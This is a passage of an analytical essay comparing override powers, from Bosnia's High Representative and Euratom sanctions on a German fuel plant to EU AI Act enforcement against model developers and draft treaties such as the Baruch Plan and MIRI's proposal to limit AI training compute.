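
Whether voters can end such an arrangement matters more than whether they agreed to it. Critics object that later voters never agreed, but that objection would also apply to constitutions, since few voters ever agreed to their own. Voters who dislike their constitution can elect people to amend it. Bosnian voters have no such way to close the High Representative's office, because only the Peace Implementation Council's Steering Board can do that.

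The circumstances of the original consent are a more serious problem. Bosnia's warring parties went to Dayton after a NATO military intervention, and Austria accepted a foreign commissioner when it could not pay its bills. Greek voters rejected the lenders' terms a week before their government accepted new ones. The Allies never asked for West Germany's consent. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a weak state hardly consents freely to an institution if staying out would do it great harm. They have the World Trade Organization in mind, and military defeat or closed banks put a government under much greater pressure.

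An agreement made under pressure can still be binding, since otherwise no peace treaty would bind the losing side. Consent under pressure may justify a power while the danger that led to the consent lasts, but it is a poor basis for the same power thirty years later.

Consent also covers only what people agreed to. The parties at Dayton asked for a High Representative, but Annex 10 did not mention imposing laws. According to Szewczyk's 2010 paper for the EU Institute for Security Studies, the Serb member of Bosnia's Presidency protested against "alarming and humiliating" pressure when the Bonn conference endorsed wider powers for the High Representative. The Bosniak and Croat members welcomed them. Within six months the Bosniak member also complained to the High Representative's office, about a speech in which the deputy High Representative had praised a dead Croatian politician.

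Buchanan and Keohane presume that an international institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. They suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaty behind it. ESMA comes closest to meeting this condition, because democratic governments can amend its powers and a state can leave the European Union. Britain lost its case against ESMA in 2014 and left the Union six years later, for other reasons and at some cost. Bosnia has no comparable way to withdraw from Annex 10.

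### Better results, and who judges them

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz grounded authority in the service it performs. On his account, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have (summarised in Rost, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, 2026). The political scientist Fritz Scharpf made a related distinction between "input legitimacy", which comes from citizens' participation, and "output legitimacy", which comes from solving their common problems.

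Raz's test is about people's reasons rather than their wishes, so even someone who loses from a decision may have reason to follow it. After the Bosnian war, a family living in another family's home already had a reason to give it back, and local officials were unlikely to make them. Petritsch's eviction rules helped the occupants do what they ought to have done anyway. This is a good argument for the property laws but a much weaker one for the imposed flag, because Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs had no shared reason to prefer one design.

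According to Rost, Raz's account applies only where people can judge the authority's record for themselves. A Bosnian driver could tell whether the new licence plates made it safer to cross between the entities. ESMA's limits on contracts for difference were harder to judge from the published figures. Much of the evidence on state-building as a whole comes from the High Representative's own reports, and the states that appoint him decide whether Bosnia is ready to do without him.

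An authority's results also need to be compared with the alternatives. Buchanan and Keohane require an institution to do about as well as any feasible alternative, allowing for the difficulty of switching. In 1998 the alternative to an imposed law in Bosnia was usually no law. By 2024 the EU had shown that offering membership talks could get several long-delayed reforms through parliament. The case for imposing laws was therefore weaker in 2024, even if the laws were just as good.

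Good results may still not be enough to justify overruling an elected government, because people can value making a decision themselves even when an outsider would make it better. For that reason, The Spectator defended West Germany's right to pass a tax cut that the magazine thought unwise.

### Fair procedure

Besides comparative benefit, Buchanan and Keohane look for two qualities in an institution. It must not persist in serious injustice, above all violations of basic human rights, and its conduct must not differ grossly from its stated procedures and goals. They treat all three as matters of degree. An institution that fails one may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough.

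They wrote the standard with bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund in mind, which generally cannot use force and need the consent of states for major actions. An official who can dismiss an elected president should have to meet at least the same standard. Keohane later adapted the standard to places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public, which fairly describes Bosnia just after the war.

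The High Representative's record on human rights is mixed. Buchanan and Keohane include only the least controversial rights in their minimum standard, such as physical security, subsistence and freedom from slavery, and no High Representative violated those by dismissing an official. But they also say that people in a society with courts and police need due process, which the dismissed officials did not get.

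The High Representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina does worse at keeping to his office's stated goals. The office promoted the rule of law for years, but in 2007 it forbade Bosnian institutions to create any way of reviewing its decisions.

Accountability is of limited use as a test, because most international bodies are accountable to somebody. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which has long been accountable to its largest donors but not to the people its projects affect. Gutic-Bjelica (2024), in *A Unique European Governance Structure*, makes the same criticism of the High Representative, who has reason to serve the states that choose and pay him. In 2009 the EU supplied 53 per cent of the office's €11.3 million budget. Gutic-Bjelica wants the office closed and regards it as a Western tool against Russia and China, but her point about incentives would hold even if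 the Western states had the best intentions.

Buchanan and Keohane would let outsiders dispute the terms of accountability themselves, including who may judge the institution and by what standard. To do this, outsiders need information and public reasons for controversial decisions. ESMA asked for evidence before it restricted binary options, then published its decision, which could be challenged in court. Buchanan and Keohane presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently withholds such information, because outsiders can detect secrecy more easily than failure.

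### Guardians, domination and democracy by decree

Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, opposed what he called guardianship, or government by people who supposedly know best. In Rost's summary, Dahl argued that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than any identifiable group has shown. The philosopher David Estlund added that even if guardians had the expertise, it would not be enough to justify their rule. For example, a doctor may know what you should eat, but that does not entitle her to decide your meals.

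The cases give Dahl some support. Six months after Schmidt rewrote the Federation's rules for forming a government, he had to intervene again before one could take office. In 2026 the states on the Steering Board argued over which candidate would best represent their own interests. Supporters of the powers can answer that Dahl was comparing guardians with a working democracy, which Bosnia did not have. They can also answer that the High Representative was meant to be temporary, but that argument gets weaker the longer the office stays open.

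Philip Pettit, a political philosopher, objects to the power itself, however well its holder uses it. By his definition, you are free when no one can interfere arbitrarily in your life. The Supervisor of Brčko has largely left the district alone since 2012, but he can resume his powers whenever he chooses. On Pettit's view, this makes the district's residents less free, even if the Supervisor never issues another order. To be free, they would need an effective way to contest the Supervisor's decisions.

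Pettit's argument also counts against the local authorities that an outsider restrains. The Bosniak shopkeeper in Brčko whose attackers the police never arrested had more to fear from local officials than from a foreign Supervisor. An override power can therefore reduce domination of a minority while creating a new source of domination for everyone. Courts can limit the override power without removing the minority's protection, so the High Representative's resistance to review is especially hard to defend.

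Another objection is that nobody can teach self-government by decree. In January 2000, four Sarajevo intellectuals used the weekly magazine *Dani* to ask Wolfgang Petritsch, the international High Representative in Bosnia and Herzegovina, to suspend every parliament there and run the country as a protectorate for a year. He refused, replying that people learn to run a country only by doing it. He added that he would impose the laws any state needs if parliament failed to pass them.

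Petritsch's position was awkward but not absurd, because some decrees protect elected institutions. After the 1998 elections, Nikola Poplašen, the president of Republika Srpska, refused for almost six months to nominate a prime minister who had a majority in its parliament. Westendorp overruled an elected official when he dismissed Poplašen in March 1999, but Poplašen was stopping an elected majority from governing. A High Representative who writes an economic policy himself can't justify it this way.

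### How Szewczyk judged imposed laws and dismissals

In his EUISS paper, Szewczyk tries to separate the acceptable decisions from the rest. He counts 895 decisions up to the beginning of 2010, including 183 removals and suspensions and 95 economic measures. He uses a theory by the American scholars Harold Lasswell and Myres McDougal, who held that a decision is legitimate if it comes from an authorised process and serves the common interests of those with the power to affect it. For Bosnia, he takes the authorised process from the Dayton agreement.

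He judges imposed laws by category and considers them legitimate as a last resort if they preserve peace, promote the democratic process or protect human rights. He thinks most economic decisions fail this test, and he would let the power over the economy lapse, along with the powers over the media, Mostar and war crimes suspects. He would keep the powers over the courts, property and refugee return, removals, and state symbols and constitutional matters.

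These purposes are sensible, but the categories are too broad to serve them well. Szewczyk writes that it was unclear how the design of a flag or banknote protected peace or human rights, yet he would let the High Representative keep the power over state symbols. An economic decision might prevent violence, and a decision about the courts might serve only administrative convenience. The High Representative should have to justify each measure, because otherwise he could defend a bad law by pointing to its category.

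He examines removals one at a time, mostly by asking whether people complied:

| Official | Reason for removal | What happened | Szewczyk's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor of Stolac, March 1998 | Obstructing the return of Bosniak refugees | He resigned at once, and his party chose a successor the next day | Legitimate outcome, but the letter dismissing him looked arbitrary |
| Deputy mayor of Drvar, April 1998 | Failing to protect Serb returnees, a day after the murder of two elderly Serbs | Croats rioted and NATO troops took control of the town | Doubtful, because nobody had yet investigated the murders |
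| Dragan Čavić, member of Republika Srpska's parliament, October 1998 | Saying that NATO air strikes on Yugoslavia would undermine Dayton | He kept his seat, and the next High Representative reversed the decision | The least legitimate |
| Nikola Poplašen, March 1999 | Refusing to nominate a prime minister with a majority | Serb leaders resisted, then accepted it | Legitimate |

Most of these verdicts seem right, but compliance is a poor reason for them. A mayor may resign because he accepts the decision or because NATO has troops nearby. Čavić's removal was wrong because Westendorp punished him for a political opinion, and it would have been just as wrong if he had left without resisting. Szewczyk quotes Ashdown's claim that the consent of Bosnia's people was the strongest check on international authority, and the legal scholar Rebecca Everly's reply that a ruler might as well call himself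 accountable because his subjects could revolt.

Szewczyk's practical advice is better than his theory. He recommends a hearing before each decision, followed by written reasons that answer the opposing arguments, and compares the High Representative's role with that of a constitutional court. But he would still let the High Representative make the decision and leave its review to public opinion. People trust a court's written reasons partly because the judges are not parties to the dispute. The Venice Commission's proposal for an independent panel came closer to providing that independence.

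### Three tests from emergency powers

Constitutions have long let someone act outside the normal rules in a crisis. Theorists commonly set three conditions: whoever declares the emergency should not exercise the emergency powers, the measures should expire, and the constitution should be the same afterwards. The usual model is the Roman dictatorship, in which one official appointed another to deal with a crisis within six months. *The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino 2004) offers a typology of such powers.

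| Authority | Does someone else decide that the trigger has occurred? | Do measures expire? | Does the constitution stay unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Representative in Bosnia | No, though the Peace Implementation Council has set some deadlines | Usually not | No for the entities' constitutions |
| UN Special Representative in Kosovo | No | No | No; he issued the Constitutional Framework himself |
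| International Civilian Representative in Kosovo | No | No fixed limit, but his office closed in 2012 | Yes |
| ESMA, product bans | No | Yes, unless renewed | Yes |
| ESMA, declared emergencies | Yes, the Council of the EU | The declaration lapses after a month unless renewed | Yes |

Only ESMA's emergency procedure clearly separates declaring an emergency from acting on it. The economist Friedrich Hayek proposed a similar division in a passage that the Mises Institute quotes. An assembly would confirm that an emergency existed, and the government would act. The assembly could revoke the government's powers at any time and compensate people who had suffered for the general good. The institute objects that members of both bodies may have the same interests. This would be a problem in Bosnia if the Steering Board declared emergencies, because it also appoints the High Representative.

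A domestic court would be more independent. Suppose that Bosnia's Constitutional Court had needed to certify a deadlock before Westendorp could impose the citizenship law in December 1997. The judges would have had to ask whether five days was long enough for parliament to act, and might well have given it another month.

Expiry dates matter because emergency measures tend to stay in force after the emergency ends. If Ashdown's ban on selling state property had lapsed each year unless the Steering Board renewed it, the parties that benefit from it would have had more reason to negotiate.

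The rule against changing the constitution is harder to apply to Bosnia. An emergency power normally restores institutions that used to work, but Bosnia's constitution contains the vetoes that cause the deadlock. A High Representative who leaves the constitution alone will have to keep intervening, but if he rewrites it, he makes the decisions that most need voters' agreement. It is probably better to let him keep basic services running while Bosnian politicians negotiate constitutional reform, although their past negotiations have been slow.

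Formal rules and political resistance can both restrain these officials. *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* treats laws and institutions as only some of the restraints on power, and criticises the common reading of the Roman dictatorship as a complete switch from normal law to one man's will. Although Lajčák broke no rule when he changed the procedures of Bosnia's Council of Ministers in 2007, Serb resistance made him retreat. But such resistance works best for groups that can paralyse a government, and it did not help a judge whom the High Representative had suspended.

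### Did Bosnians accept the authority?

Polls that Szewczyk cites show how opinion of the High Representative's office differed between communities:

| Question | Bosniaks | Croats | Serbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported the office's work, February 2005 | 53.8% | 35.9% | 31.6% |
| Supported the office's work, September 2005 | 49.5% | 50.8% | 35.6% |
| View of whether the office was still necessary, June 2009 | 60% said yes | 59% said yes | 63% said no |

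The 2009 poll used a different question, so it does not show that support had grown. Someone can dislike an office's work and still fear what would happen without it. The jump in Croat support during 2005 suggests that some opinions were not very firm.

Bosnians also judged the office against their own politicians. In 2008, 79 per cent said that parties and politicians did not represent their views, while 40 per cent trusted the EU's institutions in the country. This comparison helps to explain why many people accepted an official they had not elected, but it is only a weak endorsement of him.

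Szewczyk weights the 2009 results by population and finds that more Bosnians thought the office necessary than did not. That overall figure is of limited use because Bosnia's constitution is partly meant to stop two peoples from outvoting the third. Most Serbs wanted the office gone, and they were the community most likely to have a decision imposed against their leaders' wishes.

More recent evidence concerns leaders rather than voters. Gutic-Bjelica reports that Serb politicians, and lately Croat ones, oppose the High Representative, while Bosniak leaders support him fully. But Bosniak parties protested in 2022 when they thought Schmidt's electoral changes favoured the largest Croat party. Politicians in each community seem to accept the decisions that help them, but very few appear to believe that he has a right to make decisions that don't.

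## Powers the European Commission holds over nuclear operators and AI developers

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has some powers to act directly on companies, bypassing national governments, whereas the High Representative in Bosnia overruled parliaments and politicians. The Commission can put a nuclear operator under outside administration for up to four months, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to make an AI developer withdraw a model from the European market. A government may find this easier to accept than the annulment of its laws, but it still loses the final say over a company on its territory.

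### Article 83 of the Euratom Treaty

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, dates from 1957. The Commission has to make sure that nuclear material in its member states is not diverted from its declared use. These checks are known as safeguards, and they depend on operators keeping accurate records of what they hold and where it goes. If an operator breaks the rules, Article 83 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives the Commission a choice of four sanctions, in order of severity:

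- a warning
- the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical help
- administration for up to four months by a person or board whom the Commission and the state with jurisdiction over the operator appoint together
- the withdrawal of some or all of the operator's nuclear material

The Commission can use Article 83 when an operator commits a breach. It does not have to show that national authorities failed to deal with the breach, so the article is not strictly a fallback power. Article 82, which is closer to one, lets the Commission direct a member state to end an operator's breach by a set date and take the state directly to the Court of Justice if the state doesn't comply. Neither article applies to material that a state is processing for defence or keeping at a military site.

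### The forgotten pallet at Lingen

Advanced Nuclear Fuels made reactor fuel at Lingen, in north-western Germany, from uranium sent by its American parent company, and regularly returned the empty containers. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) describes how, on 8 May 1990, workers left a pallet outside, near the store for empty containers, and forgot about it. The pallet still held about 147 kilograms of enriched uranium. Three days later another employee loaded it onto a lorry with 72 empty containers. He noticed the labels warning of radioactive material, assumed they were out of date and replaced them with labels marked "empty".

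The uranium went by road to Luxembourg, by cargo plane to Seattle and by road to the parent company's plant at Richland. Staff there found it on 15 May during a routine radiation check. The Lingen plant had not noticed it was missing. The company told the Commission on 16 May.

The Commission accepted that the export was an accident. Nobody had stolen anything, and the seals showed that the boxes were intact. But the company had not announced the export in advance and its records were wrong, so for several days the safeguards system did not account for a significant quantity of enriched uranium. The Commission considered a warning too mild and chose administration to be certain that the plant would change its working practices.

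The administrators had to check the plant's internal rules on safeguards, amend them if necessary, and supervise how staff applied them. For these purposes they could see every document, enter every office and give managers and staff "any instructions whatsoever". They had no authority over the rest of the business, such as its prices or investments. They had to give the Commission an assessment report within eight days of finishing.

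Germany's role was to agree on the administrators. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 August 1990* (1990) records that the German government did so in a letter of 15 August. The board consisted of Etienne Van der Stricht and two deputies, Pierre Bodry and Albano Moncada, who were to serve from 21 August to 21 December. The treaty lets the Commission alone choose the sanction, but it has no procedure for when the state rejects every proposed administrator. A government that wanted to protect an operator could therefore have delayed the administration, perhaps indefinitely, though Germany had little reason to do so in this case, which concerned a mislabelled pallet.

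### What the Court decided in C-308/90

On 6 October, the company asked the Court of Justice to annul both decisions. Under Article 83, an appeal suspends the sanction until the Court orders otherwise, and the Commission applied for such an order in November. The European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) sets out the company's case. Environment officials from the state of Lower Saxony had visited on 29 May and ordered tighter security, and the company had complied at once. It had also started checking outgoing containers for radiation, and it argued that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead of administrators.

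The company reasonably argued that the plant had received more than 350 consignments of uranium since 1979 and had never before made a mistake of this kind when returning the empty containers. But the European Court of Justice noted that the company had learned of its loss from somebody else and had admitted that its controls needed strengthening. The company also said it did not object to the administration running its full term. On 7 December the judges ordered immediate enforcement.

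By then only two weeks of the four months remained. The company's wording suggests that the administrators kept working during the appeal, but a less cooperative operator could have kept them out for the two months between its application and the order. The drafters gave operators strong protection against a mistaken sanction, but this meant that a sanction might arrive too late to be useful. The European Court of Justice decided *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* on 21 January 1993, more than two years after the administrators' term had ended. A win at that stage could have cleared the company's name, but the administration had already taken place.

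### Later warnings

The Commission has since used the mildest sanction against both larger and smaller operators. In February 2006 it issued a decision against British Nuclear Group Sellafield, which ran the nuclear site at Sellafield in north-west England (European Commission, *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006*). Jürgen Grunwald, who had represented the Commission in the Lingen case, writes in *Neuere Entwicklungen des Euratom-Rechts* (2010) that the breaches at Sellafield were continuing and that the Commission had begun with the government. In 2004 it sent the United Kingdom a directive under Article 82. When the United Kingdom did not comply, the Commission decided to take it to court, but six years later it had still not filed the case.

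The Commission warned the operator, demanded effective remedies and threatened further legal steps. The operator challenged the warning in April 2006, and the court removed the case from its register in November 2009. The Commission was evidently more willing to confront the company than to sue the government that was supposed to supervise it.

In June 2021, the European Commission warned a Portuguese nuclear research centre for providing late and incomplete information about its installation and keeping unreliable accounts of its nuclear material. *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802 of 10 June 2021* (2021) gave the centre three months to report on what it had done to fix these problems. Both warnings let the operator choose its own remedy, whereas at Lingen outsiders could rewrite the rules.

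### Four powers in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, became law in 2024 and applies in stages. It distinguishes an AI system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, from a general-purpose model, which can perform many tasks and which other companies may build into their own systems. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules on most systems, but only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

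The Act places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is risk that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely across the EU. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

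Four articles let the Commission step in when a national authority, a standards body or a developer has not done what the EU wants:

| Article | Whom it affects | What triggers it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Developers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models | Standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard | No deadline for the Commission |
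| 56 | Developers of general-purpose models | No code of practice by 2 August 2025, or an inadequate one | No deadline for the Commission |
| 81 | National authorities | Another authority objects to a national measure, or the Commission thinks it breaks EU law | Six months from notification, or 60 days for a practice the Act prohibits |
| 93 | Developers of general-purpose models | The Commission finds action "necessary and appropriate" | No deadline for the Commission |

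Anyone directly affected by a final decision can ask the EU courts to annul it, normally within two months. Unlike an appeal under Euratom's Article 83, the case does not suspend the decision unless the judges order a suspension. A developer challenging a decision to withdraw its model would therefore usually have to comply while the case is pending.

### Writing the rules when others don't

Much of the AI Act is written in general terms. High-risk systems must be accurate and secure, for example, and European standards bodies work out what that means in practice. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. If the standards bodies fail to produce a suitable standard, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" with the same effect.

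The Commission can issue its own specifications only if it has asked for a standard and no suitable one is expected soon. It must also consult an advisory forum and submit its draft to a committee of member states, which can block it by qualified majority. Once an official standard covers the same requirements, the Commission must repeal its specifications. A company does not have to follow them if it can justify another solution that works at least as well.

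In 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write AI standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The Commission could have begun to make a case for its own specifications. Instead, in November 2025 it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, and the EU amended the AI Act in 2026. Postponing was probably sensible, because most of the people who know how to write such standards sit on the committees that missed the deadline.

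Article 56 covers the code of practice, a voluntary document explaining how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. Independent experts drafted it with companies, researchers and campaigners. It was due by 2 May 2025. If it was not ready by 2 August, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules instead, again subject to the committee of member states.

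The experts finished the code on 10 July, more than two months late but three weeks before the Commission could have imposed its own rules. The Commission found the code adequate on 1 August, so it did not need to impose any. The threat of Commission rules may have helped negotiators finish in time. It may also have given companies that disliked the draft a reason to settle, because they could influence a code more easily than a Commission regulation.

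Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still obey the Act, but they have to show their compliance in some other way. Rules imposed by the Commission would presumably have covered them too.

### Judging a national ban

Article 81 is the only one of the four that lets the Commission overrule a national authority directly. It follows a procedure the EU has long used for products such as machinery and toys.

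Suppose an Irish company sells an app that advises hospitals which patients to treat first. Austria's authority finds that the app breaks the AI Act and tells the company to fix it. When the company doesn't, events could go as follows:

1. **1 June.** Austria bans the app provisionally and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
2. **15 August.** Ireland's authority objects that the Austrian tests were unsound. It had until 1 September, and without an objection from anyone the ban would have counted as justified.
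3. **Autumn.** The Commission consults the Austrian authority and the company and evaluates the ban.
4. **1 December.** This is the last day for the Commission's decision.

Under Article 81, Austria must withdraw the ban if the Commission finds it unjustified. If the Commission finds it justified, the other 26 member states, including Ireland, must also take suitable action against the app.

The Commission cannot use Article 81 of the AI Act until at least one of the 27 national authorities has acted, because otherwise there is no national measure to judge. Smaller authorities may lack the staff to test a complicated system. But a reluctant authority cannot protect a company on its own, since any of the other 26 can start the procedure. ESMA, by contrast, can ban a financial product when national authorities have not acted.

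The Article 81 procedure became available on 2 August 2026. Even if a country had notified the Commission of an ordinary ban that day, the Commission would have had until February 2027 to decide, so there was little time for a contested decision by the end of 2026.

### Acting on the model itself

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

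The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. The clause on withdrawal and recall, the harshest measure, does not repeat this condition. A court would still require the Commission to act proportionately and would probably be sceptical of a withdrawal without an evaluation. But it would have been better to apply the stricter test explicitly to withdrawal and recall.

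The Commission can act under Article 93 even if no national authority has made a decision or failed in its duties. Article 93 is therefore not a fallback override power in the full sense, because the member states gave the Commission exclusive responsibility for regulating these models from the start. A national authority that is worried about a model can ask the Commission to use its powers, but cannot use them itself.

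The duties on general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In the first months of enforcement, the Commission could therefore pursue newer models more easily than older ones.

Those months would be a poor guide to how firmly the Commission intends to act, because the AI Act protects business secrets and the Commission does not have to announce that it has asked a company for documents or begun a "structured dialogue", the formal name for talks before a request. If a company changes its model during such talks, the change might never appear in a published decision. The income tax dispute in West Germany ended with the same kind of bargain, although the veto in that case was public.

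### A dangerous model that a national authority leaves alone

Suppose an American company sells a general-purpose model throughout the EU, and that researchers in Dublin discover it can guide a beginner through an attack on a hospital's computer network. They tell Ireland's authority, which takes no action. The Commission could proceed in this order:

1. **Alert.** The researchers can go to the AI Office directly. A panel of independent scientists that advises the Commission can also send it a formal alert about a specific risk.
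2. **Documents.** The AI Office asks the company for its test results and safety plans. It may talk to the company first.
3. **Evaluation.** If the documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office consults the member states' representatives and tests the model, or has independent experts do it. It can require access to the model and to its source code.
4. **Commitments.** The company may offer to block the dangerous requests. The Commission can accept the offer and make it legally binding.
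5. **Request.** If the offer is inadequate, the Commission can require stronger safeguards or the model's withdrawal from the EU. The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure, unless the matter is too urgent.
6. **Fine.** If the company still refuses, the Commission can fine it.

A cooperative company might get through the first four steps in weeks, but a hostile one could dispute each request for information. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to reach a conclusion.

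The Commission could do little about the Irish authority beyond urging it to act or suing Ireland for failing to apply EU law, which usually takes years. It would hardly need to do either, because it can deal with the model without Ireland. The authority's inaction would matter more for an app that another company had built on the model, because the Commission might have to wait for Austria or another country to ban it.

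If the company had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone could have kept a copy, and even a successful withdrawal would not retrieve it. The Commission can tell an AI developer to make a model safer, but it can't send in administrators to give orders to the company's engineers, as it did at Lingen, or take away the company's chips, as it could a nuclear operator's uranium.

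The largest gap is territorial. The Act covers foreign developers that put a model on the EU market, wherever they trained it, and can cover foreign companies whose AI systems produce results used in the EU. It does not cover a model that a company trains in California and uses only for its own research there. The Commission could not demand the test results, inspect the model or halt training, even if it had good reason to think the model was dangerous.

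If the American company left the EU market in response to the Commission's request, it would have complied. But somebody in another country could still use the same model to attack European hospitals, and the Commission would have lost its main means of making the company fix the model. The threat of exclusion works well only on developers that want European customers. Even within the EU, the Act does not cover military models, much as Euratom's safeguards do not cover defence material.

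An outside administrator like the one at Lingen would not solve this by itself. The Commission could send people into the fuel plant because it was in Germany, which had signed the treaty and agreed on whom to send. For a laboratory in California, the United States would have to do the same.

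## Draft treaties on frontier AI and the override powers they contain

An international body could gain authority over a laboratory in California only if the United States agreed to share its own authority. Several writers have drafted treaties that would require this. Their drafts draw mainly on arms control, where the most ambitious plan for an international authority dates from 1946.

### The Baruch Plan

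On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an adviser to American presidents, presented a US plan for an International Atomic Development Authority to the UN Atomic Energy Commission (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The Authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could endanger world security, and license and inspect all others. National nuclear authorities would be subordinate to it as far as its work required.

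Baruch argued that international ownership would make cheating easy to recognise. An inspector at a nationally owned plant has to work out whether it is making fuel or bombs. If only the Authority may run such plants, the inspector just has to find one run by someone else.

Baruch also wanted agreed penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. The UN Charter let any permanent member of the Security Council veto a punishment, and Baruch asked the five permanent members to give up that veto for these offences. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. His main reason was the need to act quickly, because a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

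Within a week, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, which is quoted in a US diplomatic telegram (Smith, 1946). Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs, which it would give up only once the control system was working. Gromyko instead wanted the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

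The veto clause made agreement harder. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reports that delegates privately called it "unrealistic". It was also added late. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, the US study behind the plan, had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

The milder version would probably have failed too. The documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. The talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. According to the forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was much weaker. Even if Stalin had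 given up the veto, punishing the Soviet Union would have meant war.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from this period that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, though it may be shallow. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* takes the plan's failure as evidence that states resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity. The comparison with AI has limits. In 1946 one country had the bomb and was asking the others to trust it, whereas the United States and China both have leading AI developers and would both be giving something up. But uranium is hard to mine and refine, while a thief can copy a model's weights at almost no cost.

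### What the MIRI draft would set up

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, works on the danger from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. It thinks that building one with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. In November 2025 four of its researchers, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a draft treaty to prevent this, if necessary for decades. It would limit training as follows:

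- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** prohibited.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP:** allowed with approval and monitoring.
- **Below 10^22 FLOP:** free of controls.
- **Further training of models that already exist:** prohibited above 10^23 FLOP.

The main ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold.

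States would also have to restrict research that makes training or chips more efficient. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could make a positive decision only if both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council would appoint for four years and could recall. Either member of the Council could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

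To train a model in the middle band, a company would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector present at the facility. If monitoring then revealed worrying capabilities or behaviour, the Technical Body could order the company to pause the run until the body judged that it was safe to continue. It could also pause a whole class of runs.

If waiting posed a security risk, the Director-General could also immediately change the training thresholds, the size at which clusters must be monitored or the boundaries of restricted research. These emergency changes would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved them.

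### Which provisions would override a government

Most of the draft binds states to act through their own law. If France joined, it would have to pass a statute against training above 10^24 FLOP, and French police and courts would enforce it. If the French parliament never passed the statute, France would be in breach, but nobody could enact it in parliament's place. Other provisions go further:

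| Provision | Who decides | Effect on a government such as France's |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the largest training runs | France, through its own law | Ordinary treaty obligation |
| Approval of medium-sized runs | American and Chinese inspectors | Prior approval of an activity that France may want to allow |
| Pause order | Technical Body | Overrides a French decision to let the run continue |
| Emergency change to a threshold | Director-General | Interim measure for up to thirty days |
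| Surrender of AI hardware after a violation | Executive Council | Fallback override |
| Amendment of the treaty | Executive Council | Binds France without its agreement |

The surrender of hardware best fits the definition of a fallback override power, because a breach of agreed terms triggers it. A pause order depends on how a model behaves, so the Technical Body could issue one even if the French regulator had done its job well. The draft does not specify who would carry out the order if the French government told the laboratory to keep going.

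France would have little say in this. It could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. By joining, France would consent in advance to rules that two other countries could rewrite. To leave, it would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its monitored chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. It would lose most of its AI industry as a result.

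The two Council members would have much more protection. China could block a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, even if the site was Chinese. The Council also could not find China in violation without China's agreement. The emergency power might not bind either country at all, because each can veto the Technical Body's decisions and the draft does not suspend that veto during the thirty days.

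The main exception is the approval of individual training runs. A Chinese inspector could refuse to let an American company start a run in Texas, and the US government could not overrule the refusal. An American inspector would have the same power in China.

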